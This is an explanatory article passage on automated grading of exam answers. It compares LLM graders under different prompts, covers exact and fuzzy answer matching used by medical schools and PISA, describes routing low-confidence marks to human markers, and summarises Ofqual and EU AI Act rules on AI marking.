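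The standard prompt contained the question, its rubric, a reference solution and a breakdown of the marks, and described the model as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". With this prompt, Gemini 3 Flash was the best model on the vision exam, with a mean absolute error of 1.64 marks out of 35. The two human markers differed by 2.61 marks on average.

That comparison favors the model, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their quirks, so Habibullah and colleagues also compared the model with each person separately. The model was 2.23 marks away from one marker and 1.92 from the other, an average of about 2.1, so it was still closer to them than they were to each other. Some other leading models did worse, with errors of 2.43 marks for GPT-5.5 and 3.54 for Claude Opus 5. Errors for 17 open models, which anyone can download and run, ranged from 2.85 to 7.49.

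The researchers then replaced the description of the teaching assistant with a harsher one. They told the model to award "the MINIMUM defensible score" for incomplete or faulty work, and ended with the instruction "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

With this change, 14 of the 17 open models had an error of 8 marks or more. An error of 8 marks is about three times the gap between the human markers and more than the researchers count as usable. Two models gave practically every student zero, and a third gave an average of 0.56 marks out of 35. Larger size did little to prevent these errors. A model with 106 billion parameters had an error of 21 marks, while one with 7 billion was just within the usable range.

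The researchers tested the sentences separately on three models. The table gives the error in marks out of 35.

| Model | Standard prompt | "Harsh" only | Plus minimum score | Plus no partial credit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

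The two rules about withholding credit caused most of the error, and the word "harsh" added little. The average student deserved about 26 marks, so an error of 26 means that the model was giving almost no marks. When the researchers called Mistral a "fair" teaching assistant but kept both rules, its error was still 25.05.

The ban on partial credit contradicts a rubric that divides each question into small marks, and some models seem to have followed both instructions. In one case, both human markers gave a student 12 out of 12 for a question, while Qwen listed parts of the answer worth 10 marks in its written explanation but returned a score of 0. If this conflict caused the errors, removing the breakdown of marks should have reduced them. The errors instead became larger in all five models that the researchers tried, though only slightly in one, so the researchers leave the cause open.

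The rule also depended on whether a task ran correctly. The models read the students' code but never ran it, so they had to guess.

Asking for one rubric item at a time did not fix the marking either. With the harsh instructions still in place, only one of the four models tested this way returned to the usable range. A teacher who wants all-or-nothing marking might do better to have the model mark each point under a neutral prompt and let the software calculate the total. The study did not test this, but it would keep the damaging sentence out of the prompt.

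The leading closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, did much better under the harsh instructions. They became stricter than the human markers but continued to mark. On the vision exam, GPT-5.5's error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 marks, Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.86 to 2.75.

### Strict and lenient instructions on a different exam

On the machine learning exam, the same harsh instructions made ten of the open models worse and seven better. Four of the ten ended up outside the usable range, including one that gave every student zero.

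The seven models improved because they had been too generous. Under the standard prompt, for example, Qwen3-Coder-30B gave students 10.4 marks too many on average. Under the harsh instructions it gave 1.6 too few, and its mean absolute error fell from 11.12 to 5.58. The instructions offset the model's generosity without making it better at recognising good work. On the vision exam, where it was already slightly too strict, the same instructions raised its error from 4.50 to 14.91.

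Lenient instructions worked in a similar way. Habibullah and colleagues report how far each model's average mark was above or below the human average, and these figures show how much the instruction changed the model's average. The percentages below give that change as a share of the available marks.

| Model | Vision: standard | Vision: lenient | Moved by | Machine learning: standard | Machine learning: lenient | Moved by |
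|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.82 | +0.82 | 5% | +1.18 | +3.46 | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.65 | +1.13 | 8% | +1.23 | +5.83 | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | −4.45 | +1.00 | 16% | −1.95 | +7.94 | 15% |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | −1.78 | +4.01 | 17% | +5.98 | +17.80 | 18% |

Leniency shifted each model's grades by about the same share of the marks on both exams. Whether this helped depended on how harshly the model had been marking before. GPT-5.4 had been marking the vision exam harshly, so leniency cut its error from 4.69 to 2.69 marks. On the machine learning exam it had been only slightly harsh, and leniency raised its error from 4.30 to 8.30 marks.

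Asking one of these models to be lenient seems to have much the same effect as adding a fixed percentage to everyone's mark. The harsh instructions had much less regular effects, and four models and two exams from one university are not enough to establish a rule.

### Taking away the reference solution

Removing the reference solution from the prompt also changed how strict the models were. On the vision exam, Gemini Flash-Lite went from giving 1.78 marks too few to 3.30 too many, and its error rose from 3.34 to 4.13. On the machine learning exam, its error rose from 7.53 to 12.46. The model seems to have accepted incomplete work, as the graders in Turku may have.

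One open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, however, graded the vision exam more accurately without the reference solution, and its error fell by more than 3 marks. Its explanations showed that, with the reference, it had often penalised students for harmless differences, such as other variable names or another order of layers in a neural network. This is the closest the study comes to paraphrase, since students lost marks for equivalent code written differently. On the machine learning exam, removing the reference barely changed the same model's error, which went from 4.57 to 4.73.

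Training on real marks worked more dependably than any change to the prompt. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on about 3,900 answers from the two exams, using the human markers' scores. On vision exam scripts that the models had not seen, their errors fell from between 4.06 and 7.99 marks to between 1.75 and 2.01. After training, the harsh instructions changed their errors by at most 0.32 marks on either exam. As in the biology study, programs trained on many of the markers' decisions handled partial credit better than those given only instructions. However, this training requires hundreds of marked scripts.

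### A baseline and a liberal policy on a mathematics exam

In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, six models marked 28 students' work on a seven-question exam in discrete mathematics, which covers topics such as sets, proofs and algorithms. The two versions of the prompt set different standards of evidence rather than describing a harsh or kind marker. The baseline version required explicit evidence and complete justification. The liberal version gave credit for a valid mathematical idea even if the notation or presentation was poor, but told the model not to assume reasoning that the student had not written down.

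The table shows the average error in marks, both per question and on the exam total, and the correlation between the models' totals and the human markers' totals.

| Model | Question error, baseline | Question error, liberal | Total error, baseline | Total error, liberal | Correlation, baseline | Correlation, liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.48 | 1.88 | 12.66 | 8.00 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
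| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50 | 2.01 | 12.46 | 8.16 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2.22 | 1.89 | 14.70 | 11.79 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 | 1.87 | 15.96 | 11.25 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 2.02 | 16.29 | 11.14 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49 | 2.11 | 18.39 | 13.75 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The liberal policy reduced the average error of every model. Most of the baseline errors were in the same direction. ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking's errors on individual questions add up to about 16 marks, almost exactly its error on the total, which can happen only if errors on different questions rarely cancel out. Since a more generous policy reduced these errors, the model must have marked too harshly on nearly every question.

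Even the smallest error on the total, 8 marks, is large for this class, where only about 30 marks separated the best student from the worst, judging by the study's figures. An error of that size could easily move a typical student past many classmates. The correlations are also weak, and the liberal policy did little to improve them. Under that policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks came closer to the human marks on average, but its ranking of the students got worse. A teacher who needs fair marks could reasonably prefer a different prompt from a teacher who needs the right ranking.

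Results on some questions also differed from the averages over all seven. On one question, the liberal policy cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's error from 2.50 to 1.18 marks. On another, it raised the error from 2.61 to 2.93, and the correlation with the human marks fell from 0.42 to 0.08. No model matched the human mark exactly on more than 22% of answers on average.

The researchers introduced the liberal policy because early results had looked too harsh, then tested it on the same exam, so it was likely to help there. The result does not show that it would help on an exam that the models already graded generously. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* warns that a liberal prompt can lead the model to award too many marks, and recommends that the model identify the part of the student's answer that earns each mark.

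Some of the results may also reflect the software, because the researchers used the companies' ordinary chat products. Gemini 3.5 Flash marked acceptably only after they split the data into three parts, which could help explain its near-zero correlation. The totals may also contain a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6's baseline error on the total is 18.39 marks, but its seven question errors add up to only about 17.4, and one missing score does not seem enough to explain the difference. The study reports only one human mark for each answer, so we don't know how much two mathematics teachers would have differed on the same 28 scripts.

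## Accepting matches automatically and sending the rest to a person

Many of the graders described so far are too inaccurate to mark an important exam alone, but even a simple one can be reliable on some answers. A teacher can leave those to the program and read the rest.

Exact matching suits this arrangement because an answer identical to one that a teacher has approved for the same question is almost certainly right. An answer that matches nothing in the key may be wrong, or it may be correct but worded in a way nobody listed. Ordinary quiz software treats both results as conclusive, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A better rule is to give the mark for a match and send every other answer to a person.

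A match is strong evidence that an answer is correct only if three conditions hold. The whole answer has to match, because a rule that only checks whether the answer contains the key's wording also accepts "it is not the mitochondria". The clean-up must not remove anything that matters, such as the "A" in "vitamin A". The key entry also has to be right.

### What a teacher has to read in a class of 300

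In an invented example, 300 students answer the question "Where in the cell does most aerobic respiration take place?" The key contains "mitochondria" and "mitochondrion", and the program ignores capitalization, punctuation and articles.

| Answer after clean-up | Students | In the key? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mitochondria" | 130 | Yes | 130 |
| "mitochondrion" | 40 | Yes | 40 |
| "in mitochondria" | 20 | No | 20 |
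| "nucleus" | 30 | No | 0 |
| "cytoplasm" | 15 | No | 0 |
| 60 other wordings | 65 | No | 28 |

The program accepts 170 answers, all of them correct, and leaves 130 for a person to mark. Answers that don't match the key are more likely to be wrong, since only 37% of them are correct, compared with 73% of all answers. But rejecting all 130 would deny the mark to 48 students, or 22% of the 218 who earned it.

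The teacher now has 130 answers to read instead of 300. If the software lists identical answers only once, the teacher has 63 wordings to judge. Accepting "in mitochondria" gives 20 students the mark, and rejecting "nucleus" marks another 30 answers wrong.

Suppose the program saves these decisions and another 300 students answer in the same proportions the next year. It can now mark the five common wordings, which cover 235 answers. But the teacher still has about 60 wordings to read, because students rarely repeat a phrase that only one person used the year before. Once the software groups identical answers, a longer key therefore does little to reduce the teacher's reading. If the question asked for a full-sentence explanation, almost every answer could be unique and the teacher would have to read nearly all of them.

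### Very short answers in medical exams

Very short answer questions, which medical schools use, fit this method well. They ask for a few words, such as a diagnosis or the next test to order. Supporters argue that they resemble medical practice more closely than multiple choice does, because doctors do not get a list of options with each patient. Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, asked 266 students at Imperial College London the same 15 questions in both forms. One was about a patient with suspected ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Only 42 students wrote that they would test for ketones, but another 165 chose that test when they saw it in a list.

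Sam and colleagues marked the written answers in a spreadsheet, using its filter to show each distinct answer once. Students gave 19 distinct answers to a question about a heart tracing, and the markers accepted seven as variants of "pericarditis", an inflammation around the heart. Each question took no more than two minutes to mark for the whole group.

The markers at Imperial judged every wording after the exam. *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions* (van Wijk, Janse and colleagues, 2023) describes a different process at Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands. Teachers there approved a key of answers in advance, and the software automatically accepted answers that matched it. One teacher then reviewed every other answer, added valid ones to the key, and consulted a colleague when in doubt.

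| | First year | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 308 | 338 |
| Questions timed | 7 | 22 |
| Average review time per question | 2 min 20 s | 1 min 58 s |
| Average extra time for comments and consulting colleagues | 2 min 9 s | 36 s |

In the second year, the 22 questions would have taken about 57 minutes, including consultation. If every student answered every question, there were 7,436 answers, or about two a second. Teachers can work at that speed only because the software has already dealt with most of the answers or grouped them. Some questions take much longer, and one in the first year took more than 11 minutes.

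These times do not include writing the key. Van Wijk and colleagues did not have a second teacher independently re-mark the answers, so the study shows that the review is quick but not how accurate it is. The answers were at most four words long, and longer ones would produce many more unmatched wordings.

### Earlier human scores as the key in PISA

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, uses a similar method on a much larger scale, with more than 500,000 students taking part in recent rounds. According to the OECD, about a third of the questions in mathematics, reading and science are open-ended. Each country trains a team of human coders to score the answers, work that the OECD describes as expensive, slow and prone to error.

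PISA moved from paper to computers in 2015, which gave the organisers a digital record of students' answers and their scores. *Developing a Machine-Supported Coding System for Constructed-Response Items in PISA* proposed using that record to score new answers, and PISA has done so since 2018. If a new answer exactly matches at least five earlier answers that people gave the same score, the program gives it that score. In 2018 this covered about a quarter of all text responses across countries, languages and subjects.

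The program copies low scores as well as high ones. If a new answer matches one that people have repeatedly rejected, that is strong evidence that it is wrong, so a key can safely include wrong answers as long as someone has checked them. In the mitochondria example, the program likewise stored the decision about "nucleus".

Requiring five earlier scores to agree protects students against one coder's mistake. *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses in 2016 ePIRLS* (Shin, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is necessary, using data from an online reading test for children of about 10. In one group, 48 students wrote exactly the same sentence about a doctor, "she kept working hard as a general doctor". Coders gave 33 of them partial credit, as the scoring guide required, and gave the other 15 full credit. A program that copied the score of one of these answers at random would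 be wrong 31% of the time. If it compared five of them chosen at random, all five would have the same score only about 14% of the time, and that score would almost always be right. A person would have to decide in the other 86% of cases.

PISA can build up such a record because it reuses some questions in later rounds. Exam boards in England could not, because they almost never reuse questions.

### Fuzzy lexical matching

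Exact matching treats "The dog runs quickly..." and "DOg run quick" as different answers. Researchers at DIPF, a German institute for educational research, led the development of a looser method called fuzzy lexical matching, which simplifies both answers before comparing them. The version that Shin and colleagues tested did the usual clean-up, removed accents, reduced words to their stems, and ignored word order. For some languages, it also dropped very common words.

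The program copied a score if at least three earlier answers matched, at least 92% of them had the same score, and no more than five had a different one. The 92% threshold is the agreement PISA expects from human coders, and it allows for an occasional human mistake.

Ignoring word order is risky, because "The Earth orbits the Sun" and "The Sun orbits the Earth" then count as the same answer. The consistency rule partly protects against this. If people had accepted 30 answers with the first wording and rejected 5 with the second, only 86% of the scores would agree, and a person would have to mark the next such answer. But if only 2 students had reversed the sentence, 94% of the scores would agree, and the program would accept the next student who wrote that the Sun orbits the Earth.

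Shin and colleagues applied the method to answers from the 2016 reading test, which 67,070 students took in 15 countries and regions. They also trained classifiers that scored every answer. The table shows five of the 20 groups of students.

| Students | Answers scored by fuzzy matching | Its agreement with human scores | Classifier's agreement, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, in English | 27.2% | 97.2% | 88.3% |
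| Georgia, in Azerbaijani | 37.9% | 98.9% | 90.4% |
| United States, in English | 17.8% | 96.9% | 84.4% |
| Israel, in Hebrew | 17.1% | 97.9% | 85.1% |
| Denmark, in Danish | 19.1% | 93.0% | 84.6% |

Across the 20 groups, fuzzy matching agreed with the human scores on 93.0% to 98.9% of the answers it scored. It reduced the coders' work by 17% to 38%. Some of its apparent errors were probably human ones, since the coders had given different scores to identical answers.

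The largest saving, in the Azerbaijani group, is less impressive than it looks because 33.6% of the answers were blank, and blanks are trivial to score. If the program scored all the blanks, it scored only about 4% of the total by matching text. In Singapore, where 2.3% of the answers were blank, the equivalent figure was about 25%. The program also saved less work on questions that students answered in many different ways.

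For PISA itself, Shin and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which simplifying the text let the program score 5.1% more responses than exact matching, with a 0.5% loss of accuracy. Zehner, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Down the Cascades of Omethi*, achieved a much larger gain by adding other graders after the matching stage. Their system runs simplified matching first because it is the most accurate. Answers that it can't score go to other programs, including fine-tuned language models, and people score whatever is left.

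This sequence reduced manual work by an average of 71% on 3.8 million PISA responses in 11 languages. Agreement with human scores, measured by kappa, was 0.957 for the whole process but 0.804 for the automatically scored answers alone. The higher figure presumably includes the answers left to people as agreements, so the lower one better measures the programs' accuracy.

*ReCo*, DIPF's description of its scoring software, reports that the OECD plans to use fuzzy matching in PISA. The coding section of the OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* does not mention fuzzy matching and keeps the coding design of earlier rounds.

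### One decision for a group of similar answers

The spreadsheet filter at Imperial grouped only identical answers. Software can also group answers that are close in meaning, usually by converting them into vectors and putting nearby vectors together. A teacher might then see "you do not have to wait until spring" beside "it can happen in any season" and accept both at once. *Machine Learning and Applied Linguistics* (2018) calls this machine-assisted human grading, because a person still decides what earns credit. Andersen, Zehner and Goldhammer (2022) combined such groups with manual coding and concluded that this reduced the coders' work and kept accuracy high.

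Accepting a whole group at once can also spread a mistake. The tests of embedding models showed that a sentence and its reversal often have very similar vectors, so both can end up in the same group. Suppose a group contains 37 answers stating that extrusive rocks have smaller crystals and 3 stating that they have larger ones. A teacher who reads the first few and accepts the group gives the mark to 3 students who got it backwards.

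Teachers can avoid this by using the groups only to sort the answers. They still mark each distinct wording, but they see similar ones together. This saves less time but should make marking more consistent. The Open University tutor who gave different marks to near-identical answers about molten rock might have noticed the contradiction if the answers had been next to each other.

DIPF also makes a classroom app that collects students' answers during a lesson and groups them on the teacher's screen. The teacher can use it to find common misconceptions to discuss. Putting an answer in the wrong group matters less here because it does not affect anyone's grade.

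### Sending the least confident marks to a person

When an answer matches nothing on the vetted list, a language model can mark it, but the list can't show whether that mark is safe to accept. Developers therefore estimate the model's confidence in each mark and send the doubtful ones to a person. *Balancing Cost and Quality* (2022) proposed this arrangement for earlier short-answer graders. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested it with gpt-oss-20b, a language model small enough to run on their own equipment. They used 4,562 answers from SciEntsBank, the collection of school science answers that Zhao and Li also used, and counted partly correct answers as wrong.

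They compared three ways to measure confidence:

- The model states a probability that its mark is right.
- The software reads the probability that the model assigned to the word "correct" or "incorrect" when it produced the mark.
- The model marks the same answer several times, and the software counts how often the result stays the same.

None of these worked very well alone. A model can be certain about an answer that human markers would find ambiguous, so Cong and colleagues added a measure of ambiguity based on human marks. They grouped similar answers from a tenth of the collection and calculated how far the human marks in each group disagreed:

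H = −[p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

Here p is the share of answers in the group that people marked correct. H is 0 if people marked every answer the same way, 0.47 if they accepted 90%, and 1 if they accepted half. A new answer gets the H of the group it most resembles. A separate program then combines H with the three confidence measures and the length of the answer.

Without human help, the model marked 70.4% of the answers correctly. When the researchers set aside the 40% with the lowest combined confidence, it marked about 90% of the rest correctly. Those figures imply the following split for every 1,000 answers:

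| | Answers | Model's mark right | Model's mark wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's mark stands | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| Person marks instead | 400 | 164 | 236 |
| Total | 1,000 | 704 | 296 |

If the teacher marked all 400 correctly, 94% of the final marks would be right. Choosing the 400 at random would leave about 178 of the model's errors, and choosing them by confidence score would remove about two-thirds of those. The teacher would still have to read 400 answers, and 60 students would get a wrong mark that nobody had checked.

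A stronger model would probably make fewer errors to begin with. The method also needs people to mark about 450 answers before it can start, although these covered many questions. Cong and colleagues do not report how many of the remaining errors were false rejections.

### When the grader is confident and wrong

In Cong and colleagues' tests, some confidence scores were seriously miscalibrated even though the average error was small. Confidence measured by repeating the marking differed from the model's actual accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, but by 28 points in the worst band of confidence scores. The worst gap was 26 points when the model stated its own confidence and 10 points for the combined score.

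Marking an answer repeatedly can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, such as ChatGPT's consistently harsh marking in Sydney. A wrong reference answer can also cause consistent errors, because recent models follow reference answers so reliably. If a model confidently rejects a correct phrase, every student who uses it loses the mark and no teacher sees their answers.

Simple matching has a similar weakness. If a teacher puts a wrong answer in the key, the program accepts it from every student who gives it. A person who reviews only the unmatched answers will not find the mistake, because the program has already accepted the wrong answers as matches.

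Students who wrongly lose a mark have a reason to complain if they can see the marked paper, but those who wrongly gain one usually don't notice or don't object. A teacher therefore needs to check some of the answers that the program marked with high confidence. If 10% of those marks are wrong, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of containing at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is about 26%, so a sample with no errors is good evidence against widespread errors but not against occasional ones. Common wordings are worth checking separately because a mistake on one affects many students.

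Letting a language model accept answers by itself and having a person read only its rejections, as in Leiden, can fail. In Zhao and Li's results with GPT as the grader, the teacher would have to read three-quarters of the answers, and nearly a third of the automatic acceptances would still be wrong. This is partly because only a quarter of the answers in that collection were correct, so a class that knew the subject well would give better results. Still, a language model's acceptance is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than a match with an answer that a teacher has approved. Half-right answers are a particular risk, because models often accept them as fully correct.

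In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association, an industry body, describes an unnamed project that sends its less confident marks to people. The project's marks agreed with benchmark marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of answers. The association does not report how often the confident marks were wrong, the figure an exam board would most need.

### What the rules require

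Gateway Qualifications, an awarding organisation in England, explains in its guidance *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* that Ofqual's ban on AI as the sole marker comes from its definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Gateway applies the rule to all its qualifications, including those that schools and colleges mark themselves.

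Ofqual's policy does not count all automatic marking as AI. The original version (Ofqual, 2024) excludes, for example, computer-based marking in which human experts set the marking matrices and the system cannot adapt beyond them. A teacher-approved answer key seems to fit that description. A language model does not, so letting its most confident marks stand without human involvement appears to break the rule, however accurate they are.

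Ofqual revised the policy in July 2026. Its notice, which appears in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, says the regulatory approach "remains the same".

Schools in England can also ask for a review of marking, a process Ofqual explains in *Review of marking for GCSE, AS and A Level results* (2026). An exam board could not leave the review to AI alone either, because the definition of an assessor covers reviews as well as marking.

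The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and override their results, but the Act does not require a person to read every answer. It gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them, but this is not a right to have the answer marked again. Like Ofqual's policy, the Act distinguishes AI from software that only follows rules written by people, so a plain answer key probably falls outside it.

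The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these high-risk requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a school or university planning to use such a system should check which date is in force.
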